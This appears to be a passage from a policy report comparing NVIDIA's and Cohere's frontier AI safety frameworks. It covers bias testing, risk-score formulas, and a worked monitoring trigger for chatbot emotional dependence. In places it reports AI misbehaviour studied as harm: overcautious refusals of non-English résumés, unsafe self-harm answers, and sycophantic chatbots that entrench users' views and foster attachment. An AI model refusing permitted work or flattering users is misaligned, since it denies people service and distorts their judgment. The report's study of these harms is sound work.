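Covering a harm requires more of a developer than explaining why it was left out, because it takes tests, staff and sometimes a delayed release. NVIDIA and Cohere, the only companies in METR's comparison to name discrimination, are examples of what adding harms to the list may or may not change.

### NVIDIA's risk scores

NVIDIA, best known for making AI chips, also publishes models that anyone can download. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) sets out the company's framework and lists four hazards of frontier models: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion and manipulation; and "at-scale discrimination", meaning bias and unlawful discrimination that AI systems enable. It does not define "at scale".

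NVIDIA first scores each model from 1 to 5 on its capabilities, where people will use it and how independently it acts, and uses the highest score. Every frontier model gets a 5 because it has a "wide variety of undefined capabilities". A committee such as NVIDIA's own AI ethics committee must then approve a detailed assessment. A frontier model needs this review even if nobody finds any bias, although Silva and Oduro described it as a consequence of the discrimination category. A recommendation engine scores only 1 for capability, so a biased hiring tool might never reach the committee.

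In the detailed assessment, staff score each hazard with a formula:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 to 4 and each of the other factors is 0.5, 1 or 2, so the result lies between 1 and 64. Higher values mean that a hazard is more frequent, longer lasting, faster, harder to detect or harder to predict. Suppose that a hiring model very often treats people unfairly (4), with permanent effects (2) that build up gradually (0.5), are hard to detect (1) and occur uniformly (1):

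4 × (2 + 0.5) × (1 + 1) = 20

Now take a very unlikely disaster (1) with the worst value for everything else:

1 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 16

The slow harm scores higher than the disaster, and would score even higher, at 32, if it were instantaneous. NVIDIA's formula therefore lowers a harm's score for being slow but doesn't exclude it, as OpenAI's last test can. But NVIDIA calculates severity only as duration plus speed. The formula has no term for how many people a hazard hurts or how badly, so a pandemic that kills millions can get the same score as an accident that kills one person.

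NVIDIA also sets no score at which it would hold back a model. In its template, the disinformation risk score falls from 49 to 5 once engineers block toxic prompts, limit how fast people can use the model and add a hidden watermark. No combination of the permitted values gives 49, so the figure is probably a placeholder. Engineers choose their own safeguards, compare the remaining risk with the company's principles and document any trade-offs. NVIDIA's *Trustworthy AI* lists nondiscrimination among those principles. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR found no capability thresholds or conditions for halting a release in NVIDIA's or Cohere's framework.

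When the framework took effect in August 2025, NVIDIA was not developing any frontier models, which it defines as models that exceed the most advanced existing ones. In March 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced a coalition to build open frontier models. It released Nemotron 3 Ultra in June. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra 550B A55B* (2026) calls the model "frontier-scale", but the model may not meet the framework's strict definition.

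In its notes on Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA names one bias measure, accuracy on BBQ's ambiguous questions. For example, a question might describe an old man and a young man at a bank, then ask which of them struggled with the app. The right answer is that there is not enough information to tell. NVIDIA does not give the model's score on these questions, and it tested only in English. It also answers "None" to whether groups that bias could harm took part in design and testing. *Nemotron 3 Nano*, the notes for a smaller model, at least identifies age as the characteristic with the worst results. A version of the notes for an older model, *Llama-3_1-Nemotron-Ultra-253B-v1*, listed "None" under measures against bias. NVIDIA now reports more about bias than it did for that model, but nothing in these notes indicates that discrimination ever delayed or changed a release.

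### Cohere's coverage of ordinary use

Cohere's (2025) framework covers harm in ordinary use as well as malicious use, and Cohere judges each harm in the setting where its business customers would encounter it. Its leading example is a human resources manager who uses a model to summarise résumés. Cohere rates both the likelihood and the severity of a discriminatory outcome as high, because one applicant may lose a job and whole groups may suffer if it happens often. By contrast, it rates malware as unlikely in a business setting, though potentially very severe. It also treats excessive caution as a possible form of discrimination, for example if a model refuses to summarise non-English résumés more often than English ones.

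Cohere limits itself to risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today", which it contrasts with "speculative risks" (Cohere, 2025). It does not set thresholds for catastrophic abilities. This approach is nearly the reverse of OpenAI's net-new test, which favours dangers that people could not previously cause. Cohere (2026) says it has since signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, but the code's safety chapter binds only developers of models with systemic risk.

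Two months after publishing its framework, Cohere reported a test much like its own example. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on the model of that name, describes asking models to summarise how well a résumé suited a job, then changing the applicant's race or gender and asking again. Cohere checked whether the summaries differed in readability, subjectivity or how favourably they described the person. Command A passed every gender check and failed about 1% of the race checks, while a smaller Cohere model failed about 4% of the race checks.

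These are good results, but Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 2 also failed about 1% of the race checks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed none. Anthropic's framework does not mention discrimination, so a developer can evidently make its model's summaries fair without naming discrimination in its framework. Cohere adds that most unfairness in AI hiring arises earlier, when software selects which résumés to retrieve, and this test did not cover that stage.

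Cohere considers a model ready to launch if it shows "no significant regressions" from the models already launched. This standard can be low, as Cohere's self-harm results show. Given prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers about self-harm, its previous model answered safely 21.9% of the time and Command A 61.2%. Command A therefore easily meets the standard on self-harm, even though more than a third of its answers were unsafe. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered safely 90.4% of the time.

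### Would either approach suit a consumer chatbot?

Cohere says the same models would have different risks in a consumer chatbot. An employer's internal tool has a known purpose and a manager who can set rules for it. A ChatGPT user may ask about both a job application and their marriage, so OpenAI can't list the likely harms by working through a few business uses.

NVIDIA can lower a model's score from 5 to 4 by testing it for one well-defined use and then blocking all other uses by technical means. That is sensible for a model in a factory, but OpenAI could not do the same to ChatGPT without removing most of what people pay for.

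But OpenAI can study conversations with ChatGPT and change the model for everyone, which NVIDIA and Cohere often cannot do with their models. NVIDIA cannot see how people use the models they download, and Cohere has no access to customers' data when they run its models privately. A consumer developer could therefore borrow Cohere's résumé test and its attention to ordinary use, but should rely much more on studying and changing its model after release.

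### Testing models, people and society

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023) offers a way to decide where to look for each harm. It divides evaluation into three layers: what a model produces, how it affects the people who use it, and how it affects institutions, the economy and the environment once many people use it. For misinformation, researchers could check whether a model makes false statements, whether readers believe them, and whether the public comes to trust reliable sources less.

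They found that most existing tests covered only the model, but a result in one layer may not carry over to the next. For example, a biased summary does no harm if the recruiter ignores it. A model that passes every test of single answers may still draw someone away from their friends. The table applies the three layers to the omitted harms.

| Harm | The model | People who use it | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
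| Emotional dependence | Does it encourage exclusive attachment in simulated conversations? | Do users become more attached over several weeks? | Do people spend less time with one another? |
| Discrimination | Does it treat matching résumés differently? | Do recruiters follow its biased advice? | Do some groups get fewer jobs across many employers? |
| Job losses | Which paid tasks can it do? | Do workers use it for help or hand tasks over to it? | Does employment fall in exposed occupations? |
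| Environmental costs | How much energy does a typical task take? | How much more do people use it when it gets cheaper? | How much do total emissions and local pollution rise? |

Later research has begun to fill in the two right-hand columns. Kirk and colleagues measured attachment in people, as Google DeepMind does for manipulation, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records to look for effects on employment. Ifländer and colleagues add another level, the people around users, which tests of users miss. They cite research in which sycophantic chatbots made users more convinced they were right and less willing to repair conflicts, and point out that a friend or partner can suffer without using the chatbot.

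Weidinger and colleagues also divide the work among three groups. Model developers are best placed to test the models, companies that build products can study the users, and public bodies can study society, although their responsibilities overlap. OpenAI and Anthropic both develop models and run popular chatbots, so under this division they are responsible for testing models and studying users.

Broader lists of risks have existed for as long as the frameworks. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), voluntary guidance from the US standards agency, gives examples of harm to psychological safety, economic opportunity, groups that face discrimination, and the environment. These examples touch on all four omitted harms. According to AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, the guidance organises the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks, and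 counts fairness as a characteristic of trustworthy AI.

But NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept, so a developer could follow the guidance without committing to hold back a model. NIST had also indicated that developers needed more practical guidance on catastrophic events than its high-level principles provided, and Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), at UC Berkeley, set out to write it. Developers now face the opposite demand, which is to broaden frameworks that started with catastrophe. In both cases, deciding what someone must do about a harm is harder than naming it.

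### Four ways to widen or supplement the frameworks

The simplest change is to add categories to the existing frameworks, so that a developer treats each new harm as it already treats biological weapons. The Center for Democracy & Technology wanted something similar when it objected to the removal of discrimination from the EU's compulsory list. This design suits harms that a developer can test for before release, such as manipulation and discrimination. The main weakness is that a developer can easily add a category without setting a limit for it, as NVIDIA did.

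A developer could instead change its tests so that cumulative harm counts. OpenAI might keep its figures for severe harm but count victims over a year. It might also give priority to fast or irreversible harms without requiring that a harm be either. The EU's code already treats speed and irreversibility in this way. Ifländer and colleagues argue for frameworks that deal with cumulative effects, though they don't propose this rule. The rule would mainly suit emotional dependence, and perhaps sudden job losses.

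The drawback is that almost any kind of harm becomes severe when enough people use a product. If ChatGPT gravely harmed 1 in 100,000 of its 800 million users in a year, that would be 8,000 people, enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. No ordinary trial could rule out such a low rate. A developer would have to track nearly every harm its chatbot might cause, or decide case by case which ones to track, which would bring back the discretion that critics already dislike.

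Developers could also adopt a second policy, with the same force as the first, based on monitoring after release. Karnofsky suggests that developers notice slow harms and react to them. This policy would commit them to doing so, and the executives who can stop a dangerous model would have to respond to the results. OpenAI's view that monitoring may work better than advance testing for manipulation also supports this design. Monitoring suits dependence and flattery because they build up in real conversations and a developer can partly correct them by changing the model. However, some people will be harmed before anyone acts, and the policy can't cover models that run where the developer has no access.

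Such a policy would not automatically have the same legal force as the framework. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Those fines probably apply only to promises about catastrophic risk. Unless legislators extended the law, the second policy would bind the company only as far as its leaders allowed.

Developers could also keep their frameworks narrow and rely on governments to place duties on whoever controls each harm, such as employers or power plant owners. The EU code's drafters made a version of this argument about discrimination, as OpenAI did about persuasion. This approach suits job losses and environmental harms best, because governments have powers over both that developers lack.

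It depends on governments acting, however, and American legislators keep using the same short list of harms. Under *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, licensed organisations would assess the frameworks of very large developers. But the bill's definition of catastrophic risk uses California's figures for deaths, injuries and property damage, so the assessors, like the auditors in Illinois, would have little reason to ask about dependence or bias.

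No single design suits all four harms, but developers and governments can combine several. Developers could add a limit on bias to their existing frameworks and cover dependence in a monitoring policy, while governments regulate pollution and the effects of automation with data that developers supply. Changing the general tests seems the least promising option, because it would let in many harms at once without settling what to do about any of them.

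### A draft trigger for emotional dependence

A monitoring policy needs rules specific enough for a developer to break. One for emotional dependence might read as follows, with numbers invented for illustration:

- Measure: the developer gives a new model to one million randomly chosen users and keeps another million on the old model. After four weeks, a classifier (a program that sorts conversations into categories) counts the users in each group who show exclusive attachment.
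- Threshold: the share of attached users is estimated to be at least 0.05 percentage points higher with the new model.
- Action: the developer stops the rollout. Within two weeks, clinicians check a sample of the flagged cases. The developer then changes the model or publishes its reasons for continuing.

Suppose that 0.15% of users show such attachment with the old model, in line with OpenAI's estimate. Among 800 million users, a rise of 0.05 points would mean 400,000 more people. Suppose also that the classifier finds 90% of the attached users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. In the group using the old model:

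1,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,500 attached users

1,500 × 0.90 = 1,350 correct flags

998,500 × 0.01 = 9,985 false alarms

1,350 ÷ (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 12%

About seven of every eight flags are wrong, even though the classifier is correct for 99% of the people it screens. If OpenAI ran it on all 800 million users, it would produce about 8 million false alarms. A second, equally accurate check of the flagged users would raise the share of correct flags to 92%, but only if the two checks made unrelated mistakes. However, both might wrongly flag someone who writes affectionately without being dependent.

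The classifier is therefore a poor basis for contacting a user's family, but it can still help compare two models, because both groups have nearly the same number of false alarms. If the new model raised the true share to 0.20%:

2,000 × 0.90 = 1,800 correct flags

998,000 × 0.01 = 9,980 false alarms

(1,800 + 9,980) − (1,350 + 9,985) = 445 extra flags

Chance alone would typically make the two totals differ by about 150. A model that had no effect on attachment would produce at least 445 extra flags only about once in 700 trials. A model exactly at the limit would go undetected about half the time, so a cautious developer would set the trigger below the increase it considers unacceptable and tolerate more false alarms.

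The larger danger is that a new model changes how people write. If harmless conversations became slightly more affectionate and the classifier's error rate rose from 1% to 1.05%, there would be about 500 extra flags even if dependence hadn't increased. Clinicians could help distinguish this from a real increase by reviewing a random sample of flags. In a sample of 1,000, they should find about 153 real cases if dependence had risen, and about 114 if only the error rate had. Disagreements among the clinicians would make that difference harder to detect, so the developer might need a larger sample.

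The developer would also have to add up the increases from successive releases. Otherwise ten new models could each raise the share by 0.04 points without setting off the trigger, and together more than triple the share. Four weeks may also be too short to detect attachment that takes months to form.

The 0.05 figure is the least certain part, since nobody knows how many grave injuries would follow from 400,000 more attached users. But the trigger would commit a developer to investigate, which requires much less evidence than permanently banning the model. A developer could publish a provisional number and revise it openly, as Google does with its exploratory threshold for manipulation.

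### Privacy

Running this trigger would require software to analyse the intimate conversations of two million people, most of whom never asked for it. Clinicians would then read some of those conversations. A list of users who seem emotionally dependent would be valuable to advertisers, insurers and the police, and dangerous if someone stole it.

A developer could reduce these risks by keeping only the totals for each group, deleting individual flags after a short time and asking users' permission before anyone reads their conversations. But people who agree may differ from those who refuse, which would make the clinicians' sample less representative. Random assignment also raises a question of consent, because users might object to a company testing how attached they become. A smaller trial with paid volunteers would avoid much of the problem with privacy and consent, but it could not detect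 a change of 0.05 points.

Deleting the flags also has a drawback, because a developer that knows someone is in trouble may feel obliged to help. If only 12% of flags are correct, any response should be harmless when the flag is wrong, so the developer could suggest that the user talk to a friend but shouldn't call the police. Systems that respond to suicide risk need separate rules, because four weeks is far too long to wait for a comparison.

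### Vague thresholds and weaker commitments on catastrophe

Developers already struggle to define how much risk is too much. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25% for defining the risk they would tolerate, often because they relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable". They also found that companies frequently used phrases such as "may consider" when describing important decisions. Adding four more categories in equally vague language would lengthen the documents without making it easier to tell when a developer has broken a commitment. A numerical score like the one NVIDIA's formula produces doesn't solve this by itself, because the developer must also define what score is too high.

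The frameworks are vague at least partly by choice. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median. Developers could therefore tighten their existing commitments before adding new ones, or require every new category to have a measure, a limit and an action.

Adding harms to a framework could also weaken its protections against catastrophe. NVIDIA and Cohere have wide lists and no thresholds for biological weapons or cyberattacks, as defenders of short lists would predict. But two companies are weak evidence, and neither gave up a stricter commitment to widen its list, since both lists were already wide in the companies' first published frameworks. Both companies also sell mainly to businesses and other developers, which may explain the missing thresholds better than the length of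 their lists does.

Putting all harms on one scale creates a more specific danger. NVIDIA does this so that engineers can weigh one kind of risk against another, but a team under pressure could then offset a greater risk of cyberattacks by reducing bias, which is usually cheaper than reducing the cyberattack risk. A developer could prevent this by giving each harm its own limit and forbidding trade-offs between them. It could also give the monitoring policy separate staff and computing power, and show the senior safety group its results only when a trigger is met.
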